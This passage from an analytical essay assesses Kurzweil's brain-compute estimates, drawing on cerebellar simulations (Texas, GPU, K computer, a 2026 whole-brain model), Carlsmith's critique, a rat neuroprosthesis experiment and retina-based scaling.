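If this is where the 10^8 came from, the 10^4 cps per neuron is 1,000 steps multiplied by 10 operations. A program with the same equations would need the same compute per neuron to simulate any part of the brain, whether or not the simulation learned to blink.

The share of the brain simulated doesn't affect the whole-brain estimate either. If Mauk's group had simulated twice as many neurons, the compute and the share would both have doubled, and the estimate would have stayed at 10^15. This is the compute needed to update 10^11 simple neurons a thousand times a second.

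The estimate therefore depends on how the programmer models a neuron and how often the program updates it:

| Time step | 10 operations per update | 50 operations per update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 millisecond | 10^15 | 5 × 10^15 |
| 0.1 milliseconds | 10^16 | 5 × 10^16 |
| 0.025 milliseconds | 4 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^17 |

Researchers have used all three of these time steps for the cerebellum. The shortest comes from *Cellular-resolution mapping uncovers spatial adaptive filtering at the rat cerebellum input stage*, which describes a model of the layer that contains the granule and Golgi cells. The model has about 400,000 neurons, simulated in much more electrical detail than the cells in the Texas model. The researchers used a cluster with 72 processor cores for exploratory runs and a supercomputer for the large ones.

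The cerebellar figure is a cell-level estimate by Kurzweil's own description, although he introduced it, like his other estimates in this passage, as a functional simulation. In chapter 4 he wrote that the cerebellum model, unlike Watts's software, reproduces individual neurons and connections.

The cerebellar simulation keeps every cell, whereas a functional simulation saves compute by replacing the cells with something simpler that does the same job. There is still a case for calling it functional, as Carlsmith also did, because the simulated cells leave out almost all of a real neuron's chemistry and shape, and the circuit as a whole reproduces a behaviour. Kurzweil's 10^15 cps estimate is lower than his cell-level figure of 10^19 because it is based on simpler neurons and counts compute per neuron instead of per synaptic event.

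### Scaling by synapses

Kurzweil could also have scaled the simulation up by its connections. He gave it 300,000 synapses, so 10^8 cps comes to about 330 cps per synapse. With his figure of 10^14 connections in the brain, the total is

330 cps × 10^14 synapses ≈ 3 × 10^16 cps

This is 33 times Kurzweil's estimate, although both are based on the same simulation. Using the AI Impacts range of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses would raise it further, to between 6 × 10^16 and 10^17. The two methods give different results because the simulation has only about 30 synapses per neuron, while Kurzweil assumed an average of 1,000 for the brain.

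Most of the simulated neurons are granule cells, which have few inputs. Li and colleagues give an average of 4.2 mossy-fibre inputs for a real granule cell, while AI Impacts used 7,000 synapses per neuron in the neocortex. A simulation of the cortex has to store all those synapses and deliver spikes through them, and it may also need a more complicated model of each neuron. A granule cell is so small that a program can treat it as a single point with little loss of accuracy, but the branches of a cortical neuron can combine inputs before they reach the cell body. Kurzweil allows for such interactions in his figure of 10^19 cps but not in his cerebellar estimate.

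One could reply that granule cells are typical, because most of the brain's neurons are granule cells. Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki (2020) make a similar argument in *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer*. They write that a human-scale cerebellum would be 80 percent of a whole-brain simulation, since the cerebellum has 80 percent of the brain's neurons. But their simulated cerebellum has 5.4 trillion synapses, which is only about 5 percent of the 100 trillion in a recent whole-brain model.

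Scaling by synapses is also flawed, because it attributes all the work of updating the neurons to the synapses. In the reconstruction above, all 10 operations updated the neuron's voltage. The best estimate for a simulation of this kind is probably between 10^15 and 3 × 10^16.

### A million granule cells on a graphics card

Kurzweil wrote that it would not be difficult to expand the Texas simulation. Li and colleagues did so a few years later, increasing the number of granule cells from 12,000 to 1,048,576. Each of the 32 Purkinje cells now had 32,768 inputs, about a third of the real number, compared with 1/160 before.

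An ordinary program running on one processor core took about 600 seconds to simulate 5 seconds. The group rewrote it to use all eight cores of a workstation and hoped to make it six to eight times faster, but it only became twice as fast. The cores were waiting for data. Each granule cell needed 128 bytes, and the program had to read or write all of them at every step:

1,048,576 cells × 128 bytes × 1,000 steps ≈ 1.3 × 10^11 bytes per simulated second

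Graphics processors can move data much faster and are good at applying the same instructions to many cells. The group's first graphics card, a GTX275, cut the time from 600 seconds to 30. A newer one, the GTX580, took 9 seconds after the programmers stored the mossy fibre and Golgi cell spikes in the chip's fast local memory.

We can use the 9 seconds to work out the most computation the simulation could have required. The GTX580 has 512 cores running at about 1.54 GHz. Each can do a multiplication and an addition per cycle, so its peak performance is about 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The maximum per granule cell is therefore

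(9 ÷ 5) × 1.6 × 10^12 ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 2.7 × 10^6 FLOP/s

This is 270 times Kurzweil's 10^4 cps. For 10^11 neurons it would come to 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

The true number of operations must be far smaller. If the program stored its data as four-byte numbers, 128 bytes is 32 numbers per cell. One or two operations on each number at every step would take 3 × 10^4 to 6 × 10^4 FLOP/s per cell, only a few times Kurzweil's figure. The card would then have been running at 1 to 2 percent of its peak arithmetic rate.

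The run times also show how little one can learn about a program from a single timing. The 12,000-cell simulation took 4 seconds on a workstation to simulate 5 seconds, while a 16,000-cell version took half a second on the GTX580. That half-second was more than three times what the group expected from the time for a million cells. They concluded that with so few cells, the ordinary processor that controls the graphics card was slowing it down. Scaling up by neuron count from a small simulation on this card would therefore give an estimate more than three times as high as scaling up from the large one.

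### What the larger simulation learned

The simulation did better at a delay of 1,000 milliseconds with 87 times as many granule cells, but it still could not learn a delay of 1,150 milliseconds, which rabbits can learn, or one of 1,500 milliseconds. Li and colleagues suspected that they did not yet fully understand some features of the real connections.

They also gave the simulation a new task, a standard machine-learning exercise in which the program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole on it from falling. The mossy fibres carried the pole's angle, speed and acceleration. The granule cells fed two separate sets of Purkinje and nucleus cells, one for each direction, and the climbing fibres carried error signals.

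At first the climbing fibres signalled an error only when the pole had tilted too far to recover. The simulation balanced the pole on its third trial and then lost the skill. While the pole was balanced, the nucleus cells were more active and suppressed the inferior olive, which caused extinction as it does in eyelid conditioning. The group fixed this by making error signals more likely the further the pole leaned, so the climbing fibres never stopped firing for long. The simulation then learned to keep the pole up for 10 seconds and retained the skill.

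The group did not adjust the simulated cells for this task, so the result is good evidence that the circuit can learn more than eyeblinks. But they redesigned the error signal after the original one failed, and the simulation learned less reliably when the mossy fibres did not carry the pole's angle. There was also no limit on how far or fast the cart could roll. Unlike the conditioning experiments, this one had no animal data for comparison, so we can't tell from it whether the simulation balances a pole the way a cerebellum does.

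### Larger simulations in Japan

Tadashi Yamazaki of the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo and his colleagues have built several even larger cerebellum models. Scientific Computing World's *Game and first set to Japanese cerebellum simulators* describes an early one with 100,000 neurons, which Yamazaki and Jun Igarashi ran in real time on graphics processors and used to teach a robot to hit a ball. *Real-World-Time Simulation of Memory Consolidation in a Large-Scale Cerebellar Model* (Gosui and Yamazaki, 2016) describes a model with over a million neurons that ran in real time on four graphics processors. Real-time speed matters for studying learning because an experiment may cover hours or days of simulated time.

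The group then simulated a billion neurons, about as many as in a cat's cerebellum, in real time on a supercomputer called Shoubu. Yamaura and colleagues say this took 1,024 processors, while *Towards the Simulation of a Realistic Large-Scale Spiking Network* gives the number as 1,280. Each processor has a rated peak of about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so the simulation used at most 3 to 4 × 10^6 FLOP/s per neuron, close to the GTX580 result. *Towards the Simulation of a Realistic Large-Scale Spiking Network* also criticizes the model for arranging its network to suit the processors instead of following the brain's anatomy.

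The human-scale version ran on the K computer, which was Japan's leading supercomputer until it shut down in 2019. Yamaura and colleagues assigned each of the computer's 82,944 nodes one square millimetre of cerebellum, with 819,200 granule cells and 1,024 Purkinje cells. The whole model had 68.6 billion neurons. Because most connections in the cerebellum are short, a node usually needed to exchange spikes only with its neighbours.

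The group tested the simulation on the optokinetic response, a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a slowly moving scene. They fed the cells that carry visual motion to the cerebellum a signal that rose and fell smoothly, like the speed of a scene swinging back and forth. The firing rates of the simulated Purkinje cells also rose and fell, by an amount within the range that other researchers had recorded in rabbits, cats, monkeys and mice.

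This is a fairly weak test, because the model had no simulated eyes to control and its synapses could not learn. At rest, most of its cell types fired at roughly the rates seen in rodents, but its Golgi cells fired 0.1 times per second, compared with 2 to 25 in rodents. This mismatch matters because timing in both this model and the Texas one depends on the loop between granule and Golgi cells. Zanichelli and colleagues describe work on this scale as mainly feasibility studies, meant to show that a supercomputer can run such a large network.

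Simulating one second of resting activity took the K computer 578 seconds. Its peak performance was 11.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so the upper limit is

578 × 11.3 × 10^15 ≈ 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP per simulated second

Kurzweil's 10^4 cps per neuron would give 7 × 10^14 for the same number of neurons, almost ten thousand times less.

Part of the difference comes from the time step. The K computer simulation used steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so it took ten times as many as the reconstruction of Kurzweil's figure assumes. At 10 operations per neuron per step, updating the neurons takes 7 × 10^15 operations per simulated second. If the program also did two operations per synapse at every step, that would add about 10^17. The limit based on peak performance is still 60 times their sum.

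The model would be very slow to use for studying learning, since one simulated minute takes almost 10 hours. Yamaura and colleagues expected their software to run in real time on Fugaku, the K computer's successor, which they said would have 100 times the computing power. By their numbers, a machine 100 times faster would still take about 6 seconds per simulated second, so the software would also have to become more efficient to run in real time.

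### Comparing cerebellum and cortex on the same machine

The K computer also ran a model of the cerebral cortex with the same software. *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* describes a model with 6.04 billion neurons, over a third of the human cortex. According to Yamaura and colleagues, this model had 24.5 trillion synapses and took 322 seconds to simulate one second on 63,504 nodes.

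The comparison helps show whether to scale by neurons or by synapses. A simulated cortical neuron had about 4,000 synapses and a cerebellar one about 80, a 50-fold difference, but the cortical neuron took only about five times as much machine time. Each cortical synapse therefore took about a tenth as much machine time as a cerebellar one. Machine time per neuron and per synapse both varied, even with the same software on the same computer.

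| Simulation | Neurons | Peak performance (FLOP/s) | Machine seconds per simulated second | Upper limit per neuron (FLOP/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues, GTX580 | 1.05 × 10^6 | 1.6 × 10^12 | 1.8 | 2.7 × 10^6 |
| Cat-scale cerebellum, Shoubu | 10^9 | 3 to 4 × 10^15 | 1 | 3 to 4 × 10^6 |
| Human-scale cerebellum, K computer | 6.9 × 10^10 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 578 | 9.5 × 10^7 |
| Third of the cortex, K computer | 6.0 × 10^9 | 8.7 × 10^15 | 322 | 4.6 × 10^8 |

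We can use these results to check how much it matters that Kurzweil assumed the same amount of computation for every neuron. The brain has about 16 billion neurons in the cortex and 69 billion in the cerebellum. If each cortical neuron takes five times as much computation as a cerebellar one, the total is equivalent to about 150 billion cerebellar neurons instead of 85 billion. The whole-brain estimate would then rise by a factor of less than two, compared with 33 when scaling by synapses.

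This supports Kurzweil, but only for simple neurons. The K computer models treat every neuron as a single point, including Purkinje and cortical cells. Yamaura and colleagues say they need to add more detailed neurons to represent the signalling in dendrites, the branches that receive a cell's inputs. Neurons with large dendrites would then take more compute to simulate, probably far more than five times as much.

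### Whole-brain simulations by 2026

In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as there are in a human brain, and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They used brain scans to decide how many neurons to put in each region and how strongly to connect the regions. The cortex has 16 billion neurons, and the cerebellum, brainstem and other structures share the remaining 70 billion.

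The model again uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and fixed synapses. The researchers left out learning because they thought the biological evidence was too weak to set its parameters across a whole brain. They compared simulated activity in normal and epileptic conditions for a small sample of neurons in the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. This comparison tests the cerebellar part of the model even less than the K computer experiment did.

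The paper reports the speed the program achieved, which is very useful for estimating how much compute larger simulations need. The program sustained 24.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 18,432 nodes. Each node has a peak of 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, for a combined theoretical peak of 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so the program ran at 1.1 percent of peak.

The figure of 24.4 × 10^15 is the number of operations per second of machine time, not per second of simulated time, so it is not the compute needed to run a brain in real time. A program that takes ten seconds to simulate one second would need ten times its sustained speed to run in real time.

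Feng and colleagues also mention a simulation of a mouse's whole cortex on Fugaku. It has only 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, but it uses much more detailed, biophysical neuron models. It used 145,728 nodes at an estimated 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. That is 8 × 10^8 FLOP/s per neuron, compared with 3 × 10^5 in the LineShine simulation. These figures aren't adjusted for how fast each simulation ran, so the ratio of almost 3,000 is only a rough guide to how much more compute the extra detail requires. Even so, the choice of neuron model clearly affects compute much more than the difference between cortex and cerebellum did on the K computer.

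### Why machine time overstates the operations

A graphics card or supercomputer reaches its peak speed only with a steady supply of numbers to multiply and add, which brain simulations don't provide. When a neuron fires, the program has to look up where its synapses lead, fetch the target neurons from scattered places in memory and add a small amount to each. Feng and colleagues describe this step as limited mainly by memory access, because each fetch involves so little arithmetic. Li and colleagues ran into the same limit when simulating a million cells.

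Large machines also lose time sending spikes between nodes, which can distort compute estimates. In the LineShine simulation, the average message was 357 bytes, while network links usually need packets of several kilobytes to reach full speed. On 40,000 nodes of the K computer, the cerebellum model took 425 seconds per simulated second, including 48 seconds of communication. On all 82,944 nodes, with the same amount of cerebellum on each, it took 578 seconds, including 202 seconds of communication. This raised the limit per neuron by about a third, although each neuron needed no more arithmetic.

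Memory can also determine how large a machine a simulation needs. The LineShine model needs at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory, and those nodes have a combined peak of 5.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s. It would need them even if its neurons required almost no arithmetic. To save memory, the software can recreate a synapse from a random-number formula each time it is needed, instead of storing it. This adds operations that a computer with more memory could skip.

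If the earlier simulations also ran at about 1 percent of peak, the GTX580 estimate falls from 2.7 × 10^6 to about 3 × 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron, and the estimate from the K computer's cerebellum simulation falls from 9.5 × 10^7 to about 10^6. Multiplying by 10^11 neurons gives 3 × 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. The 1 percent figure comes from a different program on a different machine, so both totals could easily be several times too high or too low. The K computer simulation's shorter time step accounts for a factor of ten in the difference between them.

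The lower total is close to Kurzweil's 10^15, as expected, because it comes from a larger version of the same simulation, with the same type of neuron and probably the same time step. This agreement supports his arithmetic for that kind of model. The K computer's total is a hundred times his estimate, even though its simulation leaves out the synaptic learning that the Texas simulation includes.

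## Why reproducing findings about a region is not the same as doing its job

Kurzweil's method requires a model that does everything its region does. Modellers usually have a narrower aim, and a model can fully achieve that aim while leaving out much of what the region does.

### Four things a model can match

A modeller can try to match any of these:

- the output of another model
- neural activity recorded from the region
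- behaviour in chosen experiments
- the region's whole contribution to the animal or person

CoNNear, which imitates an older model of the cochlea, aims at the first.

Carlsmith describes a neural network by Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) that predicts the recorded firing of retinal ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve, in salamanders. Its predictions correlate with the real responses at over 0.7, and the retina's own variability limits any model to about 0.8. But the network handles only small black-and-white images, and it can't adapt to changes in lighting as a retina does.

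The choice of experiments can skew a compute estimate, as it did in image recognition, where the compute needed for "human-level" performance depended heavily on which photographs researchers used. By 2020, a network called EfficientNet-B2 included the right label among its five guesses for about 95 percent of the photographs in a standard test, roughly as well as a person. The performance of such networks fell by 40 to 45 percent on a different set of photographs, taken to be more like the real world. A later network did much better on the new photographs, but running it took about a hundred times as much computation as running EfficientNet-B2.

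It is hard to say what a region's whole contribution is. Carlsmith cites experiments on the primary visual cortex of mice. This region receives signals from the eyes, but its activity also reflected how the mice were moving, and its response to the same image changed with where a mouse thought it was in a virtual maze. Several neuroscientists told him it is a mistake to think of each region as having one job.

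Watts mainly tried to reproduce recorded activity, since he checked each stage of his model with the researchers who had measured it, but he did not publish how closely the model matched their data. Mauk's group reproduced behaviour in selected experiments, nearly all of them on eyelid conditioning.

A model can also do a region's job without matching the recordings or making the same mistakes as people. Carlsmith says that only task performance matters for a compute estimate. The human-like errors of the MIT hearing models are useful evidence about how people hear, but Kurzweil's method would work just as well with a program that made different errors and located sounds equally well.

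### Which way the errors go

Most models of a brain region leave out some of its functions, which biases the whole-brain estimate downward, and include biological detail that the region's job doesn't require, which biases it upward.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A simulation of a region takes 10^9 operations per second, and the region has 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, so the whole-brain estimate is 10^12. Suppose that 80 percent of those operations go on cellular details that make no difference to what the region does. A leaner program would need only 2 × 10^8. But the simulation also leaves out some of the region's functions, and we have to add the computation they would take:

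| Missing functions | Whole job | Correct whole-brain figure | The original 10^12 is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 10^8 | 5 × 10^8 | 5 × 10^11 | twice too high |
| 8 × 10^8 | 10^9 | 10^12 | right by accident |
| 9.8 × 10^9 | 10^10 | 10^13 | ten times too low |

The estimate is too low if the missing functions need more computation than the model wastes, and too high if they need less. Researchers can sometimes measure the waste by removing details and checking whether the model still works, as Saddler and McDermott did when they replaced their detailed model of the ear with a simple one. But nobody can measure the compute for the missing functions until someone writes a program that performs them, so we don't know whether the estimate is too high or too low.

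Estimates for the retina probably contain both errors. Moravec allowed 100 calculations for each detection of an edge or a movement, and ten detections per second for each of a million ganglion cells:

100 × 10 × 1,000,000 = 10^9 calculations per second

Moravec's estimate leaves out several things that retinas do, such as anticipating the path of a moving object, responding when something expected fails to appear, adjusting to the light and suppressing vision during rapid eye movements. When Carlsmith scaled up two neural networks that predict the firing of ganglion cells to the whole retina, he got 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s, which are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's figure.

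Carlsmith suspects that the networks use more computation than the retina's job requires. One of them would need about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict the firing of 2,500 cells from an image of 2,500 pixels. EfficientNet-B2 takes in 150,000 numbers per image and sorts the images into a thousand categories. Running it ten times per second, about as fast as people can recognize images, takes only 10^10 FLOP/s. The right figure for the retina could be between Moravec's estimate and the networks' figures, or outside that range.

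Counting or simulating a computer chip's parts can greatly overstate the compute needed to do its job. Carlsmith imagines someone trying to estimate the computing power of Nvidia's V100 graphics processor from its parts, without understanding how it works. The V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Assuming one operation per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but the chip can do only about 10^14, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. Programmers have also simulated every transistor in the 6502, a simple processor that originally ran at about 1 MHz. On a computer running at about 1 GHz, the simulated chip ran at 1 kHz, so each simulated cycle took around a million of the computer's cycles.

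Nobody knows how much of what neurons do is irrelevant to the brain's abilities, so a simulation may include unnecessary detail and give an estimate that is too high. Carlsmith also points out that a model too simple to do the job will give an estimate that is too low.

### What the two models left out

The cerebellum helps control balance, posture, and movements of the eyes and eyelids, and many neuroscientists think it also contributes to language, attention and emotion. The evidence for these cognitive roles is hard to interpret. Very few people lack the whole cerebellum, and according to some reports that Carlsmith cites, a few of them have normal or nearly normal intelligence. Other researchers dispute this, and some people with the condition have severe cognitive impairment.

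If people could manage without a cerebellum, a machine that matched their abilities might need to simulate only the other 20 percent or so of the brain's neurons. Carlsmith doubts that leaving it out would save 80 percent of the compute, because the cerebellum has only about 10 percent of the brain's mass and uses less than 10 percent of its energy. He also thinks some human skills, such as neurosurgery and calligraphy, probably depend on it.

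These other roles may not affect Kurzweil's cerebellar estimate much, even though the Texas simulation performs none of them. The wiring of the cerebellar cortex is similar throughout, and Kurzweil wrote that it repeats a basic pattern billions of times. If the same circuit performs all these roles, his figure for compute per neuron already covers them. The estimate would be too low only if the other roles depend on something the simulated cells lack, such as more complicated dendrites or other kinds of learning.

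Missing functions are a much more serious problem for the auditory estimate than for the cerebellar one. Watts designed his program for particular jobs, so each additional job would require new code and more computation.

Kurzweil's account follows sound inwards from the ear and omits feedback, though the auditory system has many connections running the other way. Cells in the auditory cortex send signals back to the thalamus, the inferior colliculus and the brainstem. Other fibres run from the superior olivary complex to the cochlea, where they can reduce its amplification of sound. Researchers have suggested that this protects the ear from loud noise and helps people listen to one sound among several.

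Applying such a signal would take very little computation. Adjusting the volume of all 600 channels in both ears for every sample of sound takes

2 × 600 × 44,100 ≈ 5 × 10^7 multiplications per second

or about 0.05 percent of Watts's 10^11. Choosing the right adjustment is the harder part. If it depends on which voice the listener wants to hear, the program has to recognize voices and keep track of what the listener is doing. It is unclear how much of that work belongs to hearing and how much to the rest of the brain.

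### A chip in place of a cerebellar circuit

A replacement test shows more directly whether a model does a region's job. Researchers put an artificial system in the region's place and check whether the animal or person still functions. In *A neuro-inspired model-based closed-loop neuroprosthesis* (2015), Hogri, Bamford and colleagues came close to this with the circuit that learns to time a blink.

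They used three deeply anaesthetized rats. Rats in this state don't make learned blinks, so any learned blinks had to come from the device. In each trial the rat heard a burst of noise, and 300 milliseconds after it began, a puff of air hit its eye. Electrodes recorded from the pontine nucleus, which relays sounds to the cerebellum, and from the inferior olive, which relays the puff. In one rat the team instead recorded the puff signal in the trigeminal nucleus, an earlier stage where it was easier to detect. The signals went to a chip, which could make the rat blink by stimulating the facial nucleus, which controls the eyelid.

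The model on the chip had a single artificial synapse, which worked as follows:

1. When the chip detected the noise, it started a signal representing the activity of Purkinje cells. The strength of the synapse set the signal's starting level, and the signal then gradually fell.
2. If the signal dropped below a threshold, the chip triggered a blink.
3. If the chip detected the puff during the noise, it weakened the synapse. On the next trial the signal started lower and reached the threshold sooner.
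4. If it detected the noise without the puff, it strengthened the synapse, so the learned blink gradually disappeared once the puffs stopped.

In a real cerebellum, a well-timed blink also suppresses the signal from the inferior olive. The team's system showed the same effect without being programmed to, because the electrical pulses that caused the blink drowned out the recording of the puff.

All three rats began to blink in response to the noise, after 16 to 55 trials without doing so. These are the results from the last third of training:

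| Rat | Trials with noise detected | Trials with puff detected | Trials with a learned blink | Average start of blink |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 71% | 93% | 45% | 313 ms |
| 20 | 40% | 29% | 22.5% | 342 ms |
| 21 | 55% | 43% | 50% | 169 ms |

The two detection rates cover more than the last third. Rat 20 learned least, probably because the chip so often missed the noise or the puff. In rat 21, the chip also detected about one puff per second that had not happened. These false detections weakened the synapse too much, so the blinks came early and did not disappear completely when the puffs stopped. The other two rats lost the response within 17 trials.

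The experiment is good evidence that a very simple model can learn from real signals in a living brain, which are much messier than the inputs Mauk's group gave its simulation. It is weaker evidence that the model could replace the cerebellum, because Hogri and colleagues didn't remove or damage the cerebellum. They write that the next step would be to test awake animals with cerebellar damage, and they expect the noise and the puff to be harder to detect in an animal that is moving.

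The blinks were also crude. A trained animal starts to close its eye 100 to 200 milliseconds before the puff, so that the eye is most fully closed when the puff arrives. In two of the three rats, the average blink began just after the puff did. The chip gave every blink the same strength and duration, while a real cerebellum controls how the eyelid moves. The team also set the size of each change in the synapse so that the rats would learn within 60 trials, although a normal rat needs 300 to 500. Hogri and colleagues say that the device does not fully restore the function of the cerebellum, and that its success doesn't prove that the model accurately describes how the cerebellum learns.

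The chip is analogue, so we can't count its operations directly. A digital version of the model would have to lower the signal, compare it with the threshold and check for the noise and the puff. If that takes 10 operations and happens a thousand times per second, the total is 10^4 operations per second. Filtering the recordings would take more, but a real cerebellum doesn't have to do that. The Texas simulation needed 10^8 operations per second, ten thousand times as many, for a better version of the same behaviour.

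Suppose we now treat the chip as a replacement for the 10^4 neurons that Kurzweil counted in the Texas simulation. Dividing by the same region share gives a whole-brain estimate of

10^4 ÷ 10^-7 = 10^11 operations per second

That is one operation per second for each neuron, which is implausibly low. The device passed a test on one behaviour, but ten thousand cerebellar neurons can do more than produce a simple blink about half the time.

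### Other replacement tests

Hogri and colleagues describe two earlier devices that stood in for more complicated circuits, one in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and one in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. Both used "black box" models, which are equations fitted to turn the signals recorded going into a healthy circuit into the signals recorded coming out. Such a model can reproduce behaviour that the animal has already learned, but the existing ones couldn't learn anything new. The chip in the rats could learn, but it started with none of the animal's past experience. Hogri and colleagues compare the two kinds of device to two kinds of amnesia.

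A black-box model can pass a replacement test while leaving out learning, one of the main things the region does. If learning takes a lot of computation, an estimate based on that model will be too low.

The cochlear implant, the best-known replacement for part of the hearing system, bypasses the hair cells and stimulates the auditory nerve with at most a couple of dozen electrodes. Many users can follow speech in a quiet room but often have trouble with background noise, music and locating sounds. If understanding speech in quiet were the only test, we might conclude that an artificial ear needs about twenty channels instead of the 600 in Watts's model. The missing channels matter for the harder tasks, although the implant's limits also come from how well electrodes can stimulate the nerve.

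Newer projects have made progress in connecting electronics to the brain, but that is different from replacing a region:

- *Closed-loop neuromodulation* describes implants that read movement commands from the cortex and stimulate the spinal cord below an injury. Some paralysed people can stand and walk again with assistance. The implant replaces a broken connection, and the person's own brain still plans the movement.
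- *Manipulation of neuronal activity by an artificial spiking neural network* connected simulated neurons to the brains of monkeys, in order to influence the activity of real ones.
- *BiœmuS* presents a system that simulates spiking neurons in real time and can interact with living cells. It discusses the long-term replacement of damaged brain areas as a goal, and one that would require understanding how those areas behave.
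- *From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere* proposes chips that would take over the work of lost parts of the cortex, learning from living tissue before surgeons implant them. It describes this use as hypothetical.

Neither Watts's software nor the Texas simulation seems to have been tested as a replacement for the brain region it models. The closest Watts came was the phone chip, which did a useful job for callers but did not replace any part of a listener's brain.

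### When the artificial pancreas is a good comparison

Kurzweil would probably say that this is too much to require of a model. He saw no reason for an artificial pancreas to copy the body's insulin-releasing islet cells if it kept blood sugar at a healthy level.

This is a good argument when engineers can say exactly what the job is. For blood sugar, the device has to keep one measurable quantity between two limits, and a blood test will show whether it has succeeded. Similarly, a program that locates a single sound takes the signal at each ear as input, and anyone can measure its error against the sound's true direction. So Watts could replace the brain's delay lines with a program that matches peaks, as long as it was accurate enough.

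But an artificial pancreas does only part of what a pancreas does. The islets, which release insulin, are only about 1 to 2 percent of the organ, and most of the rest makes digestive enzymes. Islets also release other hormones, including glucagon, which raises blood sugar. Counting the device as a replacement for the whole pancreas would overstate the share it replaces by 50 to 100 times, and in Kurzweil's formula, an error like that would make the final estimate too low by the same factor. He may have made a similar mistake when he credited a program that locates sounds with all the neurons in the auditory cortex.

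For most of the brain, nobody can yet write a specification like the one the designers of an artificial pancreas had. One alternative is to record a region's inputs and outputs, as in the hippocampal device. But the recordings cover only the situations that arose during recording and don't show how the region would change with new experience.

Kurzweil was still right that a machine doesn't have to copy the brain's cells, and that doing so can waste an enormous amount of computation. Carlsmith gives the example of multiplying two 32-bit numbers, which takes a computer a single operation but uses a great many neurons when a person does it mentally. He adds that such tasks are a poor guide to the brain's capacity because it did not evolve to do them. Tasks it did evolve to do, such as recognizing predators and food, are a fairer test. Kurzweil chose well by that standard, since animals have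 long needed to locate sounds and time their movements.

### How much these estimates can show

Carlsmith includes the Watts estimate in a short table of functional estimates by other people, and says that he has not attempted to vet them. His endnote to it quotes Kurzweil's own paragraph about Watts. The other two entries come from the researcher Eric Drexler:

| Task | Compute (per second) | Share of the brain | Whole-brain estimate |
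| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognizing speech (Drexler) | 10^9 FLOP | more than 0.1% | 10^12 |
| Translating a sentence each second (Drexler) | 10^11 FLOP | 1% | 10^13 |
| Locating sounds (Kurzweil, from Watts) | 10^11 calculations | 0.1% | 10^14 |

The entries for speech and for locating sounds both concern hearing and both use a share of about 0.1 percent, but the speech recognizer needs only a hundredth of the compute. The difference probably reflects different programs and different ideas of what "human-level" means, since transcribing speech is surely not a hundred times easier than working out where it came from.

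Carlsmith expects all such estimates to face the same difficulties: determining how much of the brain's capacity a task uses, what counts as human performance, and how much compute it takes to reach it. To see how much these matter, he worked through an example for vision. He started with EfficientNet-B2 at 10^10 FLOP/s, then made low, middle and high guesses for how much of the visual cortex's capacity people use for the kind of recognition the network does, and for how much more compute the network would need to match a person in every respect.

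| | Capacity used | Share of the whole brain | Extra compute needed | Whole-brain estimate (FLOP/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 10% of the visual cortex | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 1% of the visual cortex | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 1% of the primary visual cortex | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The results differ by a factor of 30,000, although they all start from the same network. Carlsmith admits that the guesses are made up. He worries most that the capacity figure may be meaningless, and asks "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" A horse and a wheelbarrow can both move a load, but that doesn't make the wheelbarrow equivalent to some fraction of a leg. There may be no true fraction, in which case even an answer of "at least a millionth" can't be checked against anything.

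The comparison seems less worrying for the part of Watts's program that handles interaural time differences (ITDs), because the brainstem has identifiable cells that compare when a sound arrives at each ear. It is more worrying for the auditory cortex, whose cells have many other uses.

Carlsmith finds it plausible that somewhere between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain, based on neuron and synapse estimates, which he trusts more than functional ones. A functional estimate can show at most that its own figure is enough, and only if the model does the region's whole job. Watts's model and the Texas simulation did not, so they don't show that 10^14 or 10^15 FLOP/s is enough.

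An incomplete model can still be useful for checking other estimates. Carlsmith takes his vision example as weak evidence that his range isn't much too low, because only rather extreme guesses give a figure well above 10^17. We can do the same with Kurzweil's auditory estimate. If 0.1 percent is the right share, human-level hearing would have to take a thousand times Watts's 10^11 for the whole-brain figure to reach 10^17. If we should instead scale up from the half-million or so neurons in the auditory brainstem and midbrain, a factor of five would be enough.

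## Whether the two estimates support each other, and how they were used

Kurzweil relied on the agreement between several calculations, and wrote that he would not want to rely on any single one. The estimates based on the retina and on Watts's software were both 10^14 calculations per second, and the estimate based on the Texas simulation was 10^15. In his view, similar answers from different methods corroborate the approach and suggest that the figures are in the right range.

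Agreement between the estimates is good evidence if they are independent and could easily have differed. The models were fairly independent, since Moravec, Watts and Mauk's group worked separately on different parts of the nervous system, and Kurzweil noted that Moravec developed his robot vision methods without copying biology. The steps used to extrapolate from the models to the whole brain are more questionable.

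### Scaling by weight or by neurons

Moravec scaled up by weight. The image-processing part of the retina weighs about 0.02 grams, and the brain is about 75,000 times heavier:

10^9 × 75,000 = 7.5 × 10^13 instructions per second

Kurzweil scaled the other two models by neuron count. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, had already done the same for the retina. He took the retina to have 10^8 nerve cells and the brain to have 10^10 to 10^12, so he multiplied his retina estimate by 100 to 10,000. With Kurzweil's figure of 10^11 neurons, the multiplier is 1,000, and Moravec's retina figure gives a whole-brain compute estimate of only 10^12.

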